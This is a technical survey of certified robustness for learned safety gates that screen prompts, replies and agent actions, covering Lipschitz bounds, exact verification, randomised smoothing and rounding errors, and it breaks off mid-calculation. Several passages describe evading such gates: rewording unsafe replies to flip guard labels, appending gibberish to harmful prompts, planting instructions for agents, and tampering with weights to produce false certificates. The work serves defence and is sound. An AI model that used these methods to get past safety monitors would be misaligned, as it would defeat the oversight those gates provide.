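# Certified robustness of learned safety classifiers and their fidelity to a specification

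## Gates, specifications and certificates

A learned safety gate is a classifier, trained on examples, that allows or refuses a prompt on its way to a language model, a reply on its way to a user, or an action that a software agent proposes to take. Its specification is the rule its designers want it to follow, usually called a policy when it governs actions. Over the past decade, researchers have developed ways to prove that a classifier's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of the one it received. Such a proof, or a statistical bound with a stated confidence, is called a certificate. A certificate covers only the stability of the trained classifier's answers, so anyone who relies on a certified gate also needs to know whether the classifier follows its specification.

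*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) describes a gate for agents, which are language models that act through software tools. A tool returns a structured record with named fields, such as a source (credit check) and a risk score (0.46). The agent reads the record and proposes an action, such as approving a transaction. The gate then reads the record and the proposal, and either allows the approval or sends the case to a person. It never receives the free text that may accompany the record, so an attacker who plants instructions in that text can sway the agent's proposal but cannot change the gate's decision on a given record and proposal. The record itself can still be slightly wrong, for example because a cache served an old score or an adapter attached the wrong source tag.

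A guardrail classifier does similar work on text. It reads a prompt or a reply, computes a score for how harmful the text is, and blocks the text if the score crosses a threshold. Such a gate should block a request for bomb-making instructions, for example. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, built one by fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small language model, on harmful prompts from a public benchmark and harmless prompts of their own. Certificates are much harder to state for text than for a risk score. A risk score is a number, so a certificate can cover every number within 0.10 of it, but a sentence has no equally obvious set of neighbors.

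### Three forms of specification

The most convenient specification is a program, because anyone can run it on any record, real or hypothetical, and get a verdict. Delattre and colleagues ran policies on Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine, and took another from OpenFisca, which encodes French legislation as software and includes the income ceilings for social housing. They acknowledge that when a policy is executable, checking it directly works better than their learned gates, which they keep in those settings only for comparison. Size can still be a reason to train a model to imitate an executable rule. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which a neural network replaces a very large table of rules because the network is much smaller.

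In other cases the rule exists only as a collection of judgements. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured the accuracy of guard models on BeaverTails, a set of replies that human annotators had marked safe or unsafe. Each label gives the verdict on only one input, so anyone making a claim about a whole neighbourhood has to assume something about the verdicts on inputs that differ by a word, or by 0.02 in a score.

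A specification can also be a written description of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a prompt classifier, starts from a document it calls a constitution. This lists the behaviour to block and the legitimate contexts to leave alone, such as journalism, victim support and defensive analysis. The argument for a constitution is that it defines what to block and what to allow in advance, whereas a list of categories only sorts data after collection. This is a reasonable way to state intent, but a person or model still has to interpret the text. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a language model without safety training does this when it writes queries that span the constitution's categories, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals, and the developers vary the data further before fine-tuning the classifier on it. The classifier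 therefore learns from one model's reading of the constitution and can inherit its mistakes.

Albarghouthi explains why a specification is seldom available as code. Alan Turing could prove a factorial program correct in 1949 because mathematics defines the factorial. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a cat in an image or of a correct translation from English to Hindi, which is why people use machine learning for these tasks. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about harmful behaviour in text. It is still possible to state partial properties, which pair a condition on the input (the precondition) with one on the output (the postcondition). In one of Albarghouthi's examples, a detector should label as malware every program that is equivalent to a given piece of malware and syntactically similar to it. An input that meets the precondition but breaks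 the postcondition is a counterexample. The most studied of these properties is robustness, which requires that small changes to the input do not change the output, partly because it can be written down without defining the task.

### Why small changes flip an answer, and what testing can show

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer can enlarge the difference between two nearby inputs. These enlargements multiply, so if each of ten layers could double a difference, the output could move by about a thousand times as much as the input did. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces this explanation to Szegedy and colleagues, who bounded the growth through the layers of image classifiers and found the bounds very large. Because the classifier compares its score with a threshold, its answer can change abruptly even when the score changes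 smoothly. Brau and colleagues add that the perturbations that change the answer take little compute to find but rarely occur by chance, so ordinary noise seldom reveals them.

A text classifier's label can flip when a reply is reworded, even without an attacker. Pinneri and Louizos report a guard model that gave the reply "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5. They then had a language model reword a large set of replies, discarded rewordings that seemed to change the meaning, and counted how often at least one rewording flipped the label in each of six open guard models. Fewer than 1% of the replies that a guard had scored as confidently safe flipped. Among those scored as confidently unsafe, between 36% and 75% flipped, depending on the model, which means that blocked content would pass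 once somebody rephrased it. The unsafe figures look unreliable, since values of exactly 50, 60 and 75% suggest small groups. Another weakness is that a small language model judged whether the meaning had changed. Still, the gap between the two groups appears in all six guards.

A flip rate of this kind is a test result. It can only rise as testers try more rewordings, and no number of tries shows that the untried ones are harmless. Red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately search for inputs that get past a gate, seems to be a harder test but has the same limit. Kezins and colleagues write that it establishes "the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks possible". Kumar and colleagues describe a case in which attackers learned to append gibberish to harmful prompts, defenders responded with filters that catch improbable text, and newer attacks then produced strings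 that read naturally.

A certificate covers every input in a declared set, including those nobody has thought of. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain that robustness estimates may be too high when based on failed attacks and too low when based on certificates. A certificate gives no information about inputs outside the declared set, even those just outside it.

### The terms of a certificate

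The declared set is the perturbation set. For numerical fields it usually contains every input within a distance ε of the observed one, and a norm fixes how to measure that distance. The general formula for a difference v with k components is ‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |vₖ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and three cases cover most of the literature. Suppose the true record differs from the observed one by 0.06 in one field and by 0.08 in another:

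- The ℓ1 norm adds the differences and gives 0.14.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance and gives √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10.
- The ℓ∞ norm takes the largest single difference and gives 0.08.

With ε = 0.10, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sets contain this record, but the ℓ1 set does not. "Robust to 0.10" therefore means little unless you know the norm and the scale of the fields.

Changes to fields without a numerical scale have to be counted. Delattre and colleagues use a perturbation set that contains every record that differs from the observed one by at most d discrete changes, such as a different source tag, and by at most ε in the ℓ2 norm over the numerical fields. Their main experiments use d = 1 and ε = 0.10. For prompts, Kumar and colleagues count tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, and let an attacker add up to a fixed number of them. This set is easy to define but matches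 meaning poorly, because a few added words can reverse a request, while a faithful paraphrase may replace every word. Kezins and colleagues consider it an open problem to define a neighbourhood of text that is both tractable and meaningful.

"Margin" has two related meanings. The margin of a score is its distance from the threshold or, with several classes, the difference between the two highest class scores. The margin of an input is its distance from the nearest input that gets a different answer. The margin test links the two by comparing the score's margin with the most the score can change within the perturbation set.

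A certification procedure is sound if it never certifies an answer that changes at some point in the perturbation set. It is complete if it certifies every answer that holds throughout the set. Some procedures are sound only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. Li and colleagues report that complete verification is NP-complete for the common networks that use ReLU units (which replace negative values by zero), so researchers do not expect any exact method to stay fast as networks grow. Most methods for larger networks are incomplete. When such a method fails to certify an answer, either the answer can change within the set or the bound was too loose to show that it cannot, and the operator does not learn which.

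A gate without a certificate abstains, which means it does not allow the action and usually passes the case to a person. A loose method therefore takes up more of reviewers' time but does not by itself let anything unsafe through. Better methods reduce abstention but cannot remove it, because even a perfect gate has to hold a case back if the policy forbids the action for some record within the perturbation set.

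### A stable answer and a right answer

A certificate for a learned gate establishes only whether the gate's answer is stable throughout the perturbation set, not whether that answer matches the specification. Brau and colleagues point out that if a classifier is confidently wrong at an input, the certificate guarantees that it remains wrong all around that input. A gate's fidelity is the degree to which its decisions agree with its specification, and a gate with poor fidelity can issue an allow decision that is certified but wrong.

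Robustness to rewording and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned guard models to give all rewordings of a reply the same score. When the common target was the mean of the scores, the larger models flipped on 13.8% of ambiguous replies on average, against 28.7% when the target accounted for the skew of the scores, though results varied widely between models. But training towards the mean had pushed scores upwards, towards calling everything safe, and a gate that called everything safe would never flip. Accuracy on the human labels of BeaverTails fell by 0.7% relative to the original models under the mean target, and rose by about 2.8% under the other.

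Researchers often report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs on which a classifier is both right and stable. This is closer to what an operator wants, but it compares the gate's verdict with the correct one only at the test input, the centre of the neighbourhood. For photographs this does little harm, because a change too small to see does not alter what the photograph shows. Under a policy with a numerical threshold, however, the correct verdict may change between the observed score and a score 0.10 higher.

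Delattre and colleagues call a decision gate-certified if the proof concerns the learned gate, and policy-certified if it concerns the policy itself. They call a gate sound only if every allow decision it makes is safe under the policy throughout the perturbation set, so applying a sound certification procedure to an unfaithful gate does not make the gate sound. Brau and colleagues hold that certifying correctness would require ground truth at the moment of decision, and that no current paradigm comes close to doing this. That seems right for images and free text, but it is too pessimistic for structured records, where an executable policy supplies the ground truth. Delattre and colleagues certify such policies directly when they consist of linear thresholds.

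### Which answer has to hold

The error to prevent is a false allow, where the gate allows a case that the specification requires it to refuse. How to prevent it depends on what can go wrong with the input. In the authorisation case, the record the gate sees can be wrong even without an attack. A nearby record may match the true state of affairs instead, so an allow is acceptable only if it would be correct for the record the gate sees and all nearby records. An allow therefore needs a certificate, but a refusal does not, because it only sends the case to a reviewer.

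An attacker sending spam, malware or harmful prompts starts with an input that the gate refuses and edits it until it passes, so the refusal has to hold under every edit in the perturbation set. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, call the refused class the sensitive class and seek certificates only for it, since people who send spam don't want to make it look more like spam. Kumar and colleagues do the same for prompts because users rarely want a harmless request to look harmful. This argument is convincing when people write their own prompts, but less so when a third party who would benefit from a refusal can insert text into a document that the system reads.

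A useless classifier can also have a high certified rate for refusals. The classifier of Pfrommer and colleagues assigns an input x to the sensitive class when g(x) + τ > 0, where g is the learned score and the operator sets τ. If τ is high enough, the classifier refuses every input, so every refusal holds at any radius, but accuracy on harmless inputs is zero. A certified rate for refusals is therefore informative only alongside the accuracy on harmless inputs.

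The two directions are closely related. The gate receives only the attacker's edited input, not the original. If distance is symmetric, a gate that allows only certified inputs will also stop the edited input, because the refused original lies within its perturbation set and rules out a certificate. Kumar and colleagues use a version of this idea for added tokens. Their procedure deletes tokens and allows a prompt only if the filter passes both the prompt and every shortened version. Both approaches assume that the gate refuses the unedited original, which again depends on fidelity.

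### A running example

An example with a single numerical field is enough to distinguish the two questions. Suppose a policy allows an action when the risk score x is at most 0.60, the threshold Delattre and colleagues use in their worked example for credit-check records, and training has produced the gate h(x) = 0.66 − x, which allows the action when h(x) is positive. The true score may differ from the observed one by up to ε = 0.10, so the perturbation set is the interval from x − 0.10 to x + 0.10. The policy is executable, and with one field and one threshold, anyone can calculate by hand the observed scores at which h allows the action throughout the interval, and those at which the policy does.

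## Certificates from Lipschitz bounds

The gate h(x) = 0.66 − x falls by exactly as much as the risk score rises. If the true score is 0.10 higher than the observed one, h is 0.10 lower. The Lipschitz constant extends this idea to functions of many inputs. It is the smallest number L for which

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. Any larger number satisfies the inequality too, and a certificate needs only such an upper bound, so L below may be either the constant itself or a number known to be at least as large.

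Suppose a gate allows x when h(x) > 0. The margin test certifies the allow if h(x) > Lε, because for every x′ within ε of x:

h(x′) ≥ h(x) − L‖x − x′‖ (by the definition of L)
h(x) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ h(x) − Lε > 0 (because ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and h(x) > Lε)

In the running example, L = 1 and ε = 0.10. At an observed score of 0.55, h is 0.11, which exceeds 0.10, so the test certifies the decision to allow for every true score from 0.45 to 0.65. It certifies an allow decision at every observed score below 0.56. But the policy requires refusal for true scores above 0.60, so it permits the whole interval only for observed scores up to 0.50. The certificate at 0.55 is a correct proof about h, but it covers true scores between 0.60 and 0.65, where the policy requires refusal.

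A classifier with several classes computes a score for each and answers with the highest. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that its answer cannot change within a radius of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·L)

in the ℓ2 norm, where L bounds the constant of the whole list of scores. The √2 appears because two scores can move at once. A perturbation of size ε moves the list by at most Lε in straight-line distance, and the gap closes fastest if the leader falls by Lε/√2 while the runner-up rises by Lε/√2. Together these shrink the gap by √2·Lε. In the ℓ∞ norm each score can move by the full Lε, so the factor is 2. A gate with one score for allow and another for refuse can avoid the factor if its designers take the difference as the single score h and bound the constant of that difference directly.

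### Bounding the constant of a trained network

Because L is the same for every input, the operator computes it once, and the margin test then takes only one run of the network and one comparison per decision. But computing L exactly is NP-hard for a neural network, as Delattre and Cao (2025) note in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, so researchers use an upper bound built from the layers.

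A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector, the bias. The bias cancels when two outputs are subtracted, so the layer's Lipschitz constant depends only on W. In the ℓ2 norm, this constant is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, which equals W's largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. A ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant.

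It can be a very loose one. The running gate could come out of training as a network with two layers:

h(x) = 0.66 + 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x)

For risk scores, which are never negative, this equals 0.66 − x, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. The first layer copies x into two units, so its weights are (1, 1), with norm √2. The second layer has weights (2, −3), with norm √13. The product of the norms is √26, about 5.10. With this bound, the margin test at 0.55 requires h to exceed 0.51, but h is only 0.11. The test now certifies observed scores below 0.15 instead of 0.56, although the gate makes the same decisions as before. The product would equal the true constant only if the first layer's output pointed in the direction that the second layer stretches most. Here the output always lies along (1, 1), where the second layer's contributions largely cancel.

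The gap between the product bound and the actual Lipschitz constant tends to grow with depth. Delattre and Cao describe this growth as exponential. In their example, a 110-layer linear network has a Lipschitz constant of about 235, and the product bound is far higher.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured where the slack arises in a small image classifier with ordinary training. Their product bound was 39.9 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere in the network. That slope was only 1.13 times the steepest one they found near a typical input. The smallest perturbation that fooled the network was 1.82 times the radius certified from the local slope. Most of the slack therefore came from multiplying across layers, although the factor of 39.9 may be somewhat too high, since a search for steep slopes can miss the steepest. Overall, the median certified radius was 0.012, while the attack needed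 a median perturbation of 0.97.

### Checking the gate exactly

Complete verification avoids the slack in Lipschitz bounds by determining whether h reaches zero anywhere in the perturbation set. It uses the fact that a ReLU unit is linear once the sign of its input is fixed. A verifier that uses mixed-integer programming gives each unit a variable that is 0 or 1 according to that sign, writes the network and the perturbation set as constraints, and has a solver minimise h. If the minimum is positive, the gate allows every input in the set. Otherwise the solver returns an input that the gate refuses.

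With n units whose sign can vary within the set, there may be 2ⁿ cases. Branch and bound is designed to avoid checking them all. The verifier first computes a quick lower bound on h over the whole set and stops if the bound is positive. Otherwise, it picks a unit and splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit is active and one where it is not. It then bounds h in each case, where the bounds are tighter. It drops every case with a positive bound and keeps splitting the rest.

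The two-layer gate at 0.55 requires no splitting because both units are active for every score between 0.45 and 0.65. On that interval h is 0.66 − x and its minimum is 0.01, so the exact check certifies the allow decision, which the norm product could not.

Brau and colleagues conclude that complete verification takes too much computation for real-time use on networks of any interesting size. That seems right for image networks. A gate with a few dozen units that reads a few numerical fields is much easier to verify, and the worst-case result does not show that an exact check would be too slow for it.

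Incomplete verifiers, which track the range of values each unit can take, lie between the two. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) compares the margin test with one of these, GPUPoly, on five image classifiers. It reports certified accuracy, the part of a classifier's robust accuracy that a method can prove. With rounding errors ignored, GPUPoly reached 41.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the margin test reached 36.0%. On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, GPUPoly reached 49.4% and the margin test 79.5%. GPUPoly had the easier task, because its perturbation set lay inside the margin test's. When it allowed for rounding, GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor, while the margin test took 2 to 16 on a laptop. The comparison somewhat favours the margin test, because the image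 models were trained with a method designed around it.

### Networks built to have a constant of 1

Instead of analysing a finished network, developers can constrain every layer during training so that the product of the layer norms is 1 and the true Lipschitz constant is close to 1. Choosing 1 rather than another value does not affect the certified radius, because multiplying a gate's score by ten multiplies both its margin and its Lipschitz constant by ten.

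The simplest way to give each layer a Lipschitz bound of 1 is to divide its weight matrix by the matrix's spectral norm. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) explain that the resulting matrix stretches vectors by a factor of at most 1 but still shrinks them in some directions. This shrinkage accumulates over many layers, so the network may be much flatter than the bound permits, which makes its margins smaller than necessary. Anil et al. therefore use orthogonal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1. A square orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every input vector.

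ReLU causes a similar loss. The absolute value of x has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but both layers then have norm √2, so the product is 2. Scaling each layer down to norm 1 makes the network compute |x|/2, which has half the margin. No other choice of weights avoids this, because Anil and colleagues proved that a network with monotone activations such as ReLU and weight matrices of norm at most 1 must be linear if its slope is 1 almost everywhere.

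Their replacement is GroupSort, which divides the units of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, it outputs the larger value and then the smaller. Sorting rearranges the values without shrinking them. In a network that computes |x|, the first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, GroupSort turns them into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. Every layer has norm 1, and the slope has absolute value 1 everywhere except at zero.

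Gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal by itself. Brau and colleagues distinguish three remedies according to where the constraint enters:

- A penalty in the training loss grows with the distance between WᵀW and the identity matrix. This is easy to add, but W ends up only approximately orthogonal.
- Training adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and the layer uses a function of θ that is always orthogonal, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. The constraint then holds by construction, at the cost of extra computation in every training step.
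- The optimiser starts from an orthogonal matrix and changes it only by small rotations, so it never leaves the set of orthogonal matrices.

A useful certificate requires a wide gap between the top two scores as well as a known Lipschitz constant. A network with L = 1 whose top two scores are nearly equal has a certified radius near zero, and ordinary training does little to separate them further once the answers are right. Tsuzuku and colleagues widened the gap with Lipschitz-margin training, which adds √2·cL to the score of every wrong class during training, where c is the desired radius. The loss then becomes small only when the right class leads by more than that amount. In the small image classifier, the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, slightly larger than the 0.97 at which an attack had typically fooled the ordinary network. The product bound also became much tighter,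 at 1.42 times the steepest slope they found.

GloRo, a later method that Brau and colleagues describe, builds abstention into the classifier. It adds a class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·Lε. This class has the highest score exactly when the margin test fails, so ordinary training with this class included discourages abstention on the training examples.

The margin test can fail because the bound is loose, as in the two-layer gate, or because the network never learned a large enough margin, which no better proof can fix. Attacks can help to tell these cases apart. For Murray's CIFAR-10 model, trained in the GloRo style, the margin test certified about 46% of the test images at a radius of 0.141, and attacks changed the answer on at least 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% are undecided, so an exact verifier could add at most those to the certified total. Certifying the successfully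 attacked images would require a different network.

### The accuracy objection and the reply from scaling

The usual objection to these networks is that the constraint lowers accuracy. Tsuzuku and colleagues already saw this on photographs of house numbers, where a large network was right 98.3% of the time with ordinary regularisation and 96.4% with margin training. When they modified the network and trained it for a larger radius, the median certified radius rose from about 0.03 to 0.08, but accuracy fell to 86%. They point out that if the target radius c is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function.

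Lipschitz-constrained networks can represent the right decisions, contrary to the strongest form of the objection. For any boundary between allow and refuse, let the score be the signed distance to it, positive on the allowed side and negative on the other. This function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, reproduces the decisions exactly, and has a certified radius equal to the true distance to the boundary. For the running policy, this score is 0.60 − x. The trained gate has the right slope and only its boundary is off, by 0.06, so the Lipschitz constraint does not cause its unfaithfulness.

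Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can come arbitrarily close to any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Brau and colleagues caution that this proof applies to the ℓ∞ norm and does not carry over directly to the ℓ2 norm, which most certificates use. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved a similar result for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, even when they use ReLU. The known results cover functions with a single output, which is enough for a gate with one score. They guarantee that suitable weights exist, but training may fail to find them.

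Whether training finds them depends heavily on network size and data. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) first brought fast deterministic certificates to ImageNet, the standard set of photographs in a thousand classes, by redesigning the residual layers so that their bounds were no longer loose. Even so, according to *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), certified networks have typically stayed at 32 million parameters or fewer because keeping matrices orthogonal takes so much computation.

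LipNeXt updates its matrices by small rotations. The exact formula for a rotation involves a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation, but the first few terms of its series suffice when the steps are small. The small errors add up, so once per pass through the data the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. LipNeXt also doesn't use convolutions, the sliding filters that usually combine neighbouring pixels in image networks. Hu and colleagues proved that a filter on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign, so LipNeXt shifts some of its channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix the channels.

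The largest LipNeXt models that Hu and colleagues report reach the following certified accuracies, in per cent. Radii are in the ℓ2 norm, with pixel values scaled to [0, 1].

| Test set | Parameters | Plain accuracy | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 | Radius 108/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | |
| CIFAR-10, trained with generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | |
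| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 | |
| CIFAR-100, trained with generated images | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 | |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | |
| ImageNet, trained for the smaller radius | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | | | |
| ImageNet, trained for the larger radius | 2 billion | 41.0 | | | | 22.4 |

These radii are small. An attacker limited to a radius of 36/255 can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by about two thirds of a step each.

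The objection is weaker for larger networks. When Hu and colleagues made a 32-layer network four times as wide, its certified accuracy at radius 1 on a 400-class subset of ImageNet rose steadily from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less, with no gain beyond 64. On the full ImageNet at radius 1, the best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2% and a plain accuracy of 18.8%. LipNeXt improved the certified figure by 8 points and the plain one by 22, using about forty times as many parameters. Most of the added accuracy was therefore not certified at that radius. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt's lead is smaller than it looks, because BRONet, an earlier network with 86 million parameters and additional generated training images, had already reached 40.7%, compared with LipNeXt's 41.2%.

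Adding parameters can lower certified accuracy when training data are scarce. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, a LipNeXt model four times as large gained 3.5 points of plain accuracy but lost 2.6 points of certified accuracy at radius 108/255. Adding generated images reversed this loss. However, in their survey of ten years of such networks, Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. At that rate, further gains soon require very large amounts of data.

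The accuracy objection still matters for large and varied images. It is weaker for the authorisation records to which Delattre and colleagues apply Lipschitz gates, because a record has far fewer inputs than a photograph and the rule is often simple. Text classifiers face a different obstacle. Most modern ones are transformers, whose central operation, attention, multiplies the input by itself. Its sensitivity therefore grows without limit as the input values grow, so it has no Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed substitutes that do have one, but Delattre and Cao report that the bounds grow with the length of the text and become useless at thousands of tokens. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of the convolutional networks. Averaging a classifier's output over random noise gives a function with a known Lipschitz constant whatever the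 classifier's layers are, which is one reason for the interest in smoothing.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

The proof of the margin test assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round their results, and a program that calculates L may also contain bugs. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found both kinds of problem in the published code of GloRo. They took a network for handwritten digits that had no special robustness, and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. This leaves the network's Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged, but a bug made the program calculate a far smaller one. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. In the test set of 10,000 images, they found adversarial examples within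 that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified. Whoever prepares a model's weights could therefore deceive anyone who downloads the model and checks it with such a program.

Tobler and colleagues also criticise power iteration, the usual method of calculating spectral norms. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. Its estimates approach the norm from below, so a program that stops early underestimates L and certifies radii that are too large. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so it is safe to stop at any time. They built a certifier on Gram iteration, used exact fractions instead of rounded numbers, and proved the code correct with a program verifier.

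Even that certifier can be wrong about a deployed network, because the network still rounds its calculations. Rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are, so a network running on a computer has no Lipschitz constant in the strict sense. Murray searched for pairs of inputs that the verified certifier had declared safe but that the network, running in the common 32-bit format, classified differently. He found such pairs for all three models he tried, at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. He found none among ordinary test images at the radii used in practice.

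That reassurance depends on nobody tampering with the weights. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same. Accuracy on the test set fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But 32-bit numbers near a million are about 0.06 apart, so rounding erases small differences. The certifier still certified 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3, and for 24 of them Murray found another valid image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two models produced 204 and 370 false certificates. All three counts are minimums, because the search could have missed some.

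Murray's remedy is to require h(x) > Lε + r, where r bounds the total effect of rounding on the comparison throughout the perturbation set. The stricter test rejected every certificate that he had refuted. It reduced certified accuracy only from 95.40% to 95.17% for the untampered digit classifier, but from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the CIFAR-10 network's rounding errors before deployment raised the latter figure to 27.52%. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the Python program that applies it has not been proved correct. When the networks ran in the 64-bit format, the stricter test eliminated no certificates for any model in his comparison, so using it with 64-bit arithmetic is probably practical for a small gate.

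## Certificates from randomised smoothing

A Lipschitz certificate requires access to the network's layers and a tight bound on each of them. Randomised smoothing requires only the gate's answers. The operator adds random noise to the input many times, runs the trained gate on each noisy copy, and counts how often it allows. The trained gate is the base gate, and the gate that decides by the count is the smoothed gate. It depends on one quantity:

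p(x) = the probability that the base gate allows x + Z

Here Z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every numerical field. A majority-vote smoothed gate allows x when p(x) is above 0.5, and a stricter gate requires p(x) to reach a higher threshold τ.

A tiny step across a boundary flips the base gate's answer but barely changes p. The noisy copies of two nearby inputs fall in almost the same places, so the base gate gives almost the same mix of answers for both.

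### The bound and its worst case

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how fast p can fall. Write Φ(a) for the probability that a standard normal variable is at most a, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. For every change δ, with its length measured in the ℓ2 norm,

p(x + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ)

Suppose the base gate allows 98% of the noisy copies of x, and σ = 0.10. Φ⁻¹(0.98) is about 2.05. A change to x of length 0.10 lowers this value by at most 1, to 1.05, and Φ(1.05) is about 0.85, so the base gate still allows at least 85% of the noisy copies of any input within 0.10 of x. A majority vote cannot change until Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ reaches zero, so its certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p(x)), which is about 0.205 here.

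The proof assumes nothing about the base gate except p(x), so it has to find the worst gate consistent with that number. This gate allows a share p(x) of the noise around x but as little as possible of the noise around x + δ. To build it, compare how likely the noise is to land on a point z from each of the two centres. The ratio is

(density around x + δ) / (density around x) = exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²))

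The worst gate allows the points where this ratio is lowest, because they add the most to the count at x relative to what they add to the count at x + δ. This is an instance of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the best test for telling two distributions apart puts a threshold on the ratio of their densities. The ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, so the allowed points form a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. To contain a share p(x) of the noise around x, the half-space must extend σΦ⁻¹(p(x)) beyond x. Moving the centre by δ brings it ‖δ‖ closer to the boundary, which gives the bound.

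No better bound is possible from p(x) alone, since the half-space gate reaches it. For a linear base gate, the certified radius is the true distance to the boundary. Other gates are usually more robust than the bound guarantees.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derived the same result as a Lipschitz property. They proved that the score

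s(x) = σΦ⁻¹(p(x))

has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, whatever the base gate is. The margin test therefore applies to s just as it does to a network with orthogonal layers. Taking Φ⁻¹ matters here. They also derive a Lipschitz constant for p itself, of √(2/π)/σ, but with that constant the radius could never exceed about 0.63σ, even if the base gate allowed every noisy copy.

In the running example, the base gate allows scores below 0.66, so p(x) = Φ((0.66 − x)/σ) and s(x) = 0.66 − x, which is the original score h(x). Smoothing recovers the distance to the boundary using only the gate's allow and refuse answers.

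### From the bound to a decision

An operator cannot compute p(x) exactly for a neural network and has to estimate it by sampling. To decide whether to allow x:

1. Draw n independent samples of the noise and add each one to x.
2. Run the base gate on the n noisy copies and count the number k that it allows.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p(x). This is the value p₀ at which a count of k or more would occur with probability α. The true p(x) lies below p₀ in at most a share α of runs.
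4. Shift the bound by the size of the perturbation set, giving Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) − ε/σ).
5. Allow if the result is at least τ. Otherwise abstain.

Cohen and colleagues first use a separate, smaller batch of samples to guess which class is most likely under noise. An authorisation gate can skip this step because only a decision to allow needs a certificate.

They also give a reason to set τ above 0.5. An attacker may be able to move an input within the certified radius to a point where p is only just above one half. The smoothed gate's answer does not change there, but the procedure cannot identify the majority answer from a limited number of samples, so it abstains. If τ = 0.90, the base gate allows at least nine in ten noisy copies at every point of the perturbation set, so even a small sample shows a clear majority.

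Delattre and colleagues use τ = 0.90, which is expensive. With σ = ε = 0.10 and unlimited samples, the running gate passes step 5 when

(0.66 − x)/0.10 − 1 ≥ Φ⁻¹(0.90) ≈ 1.28

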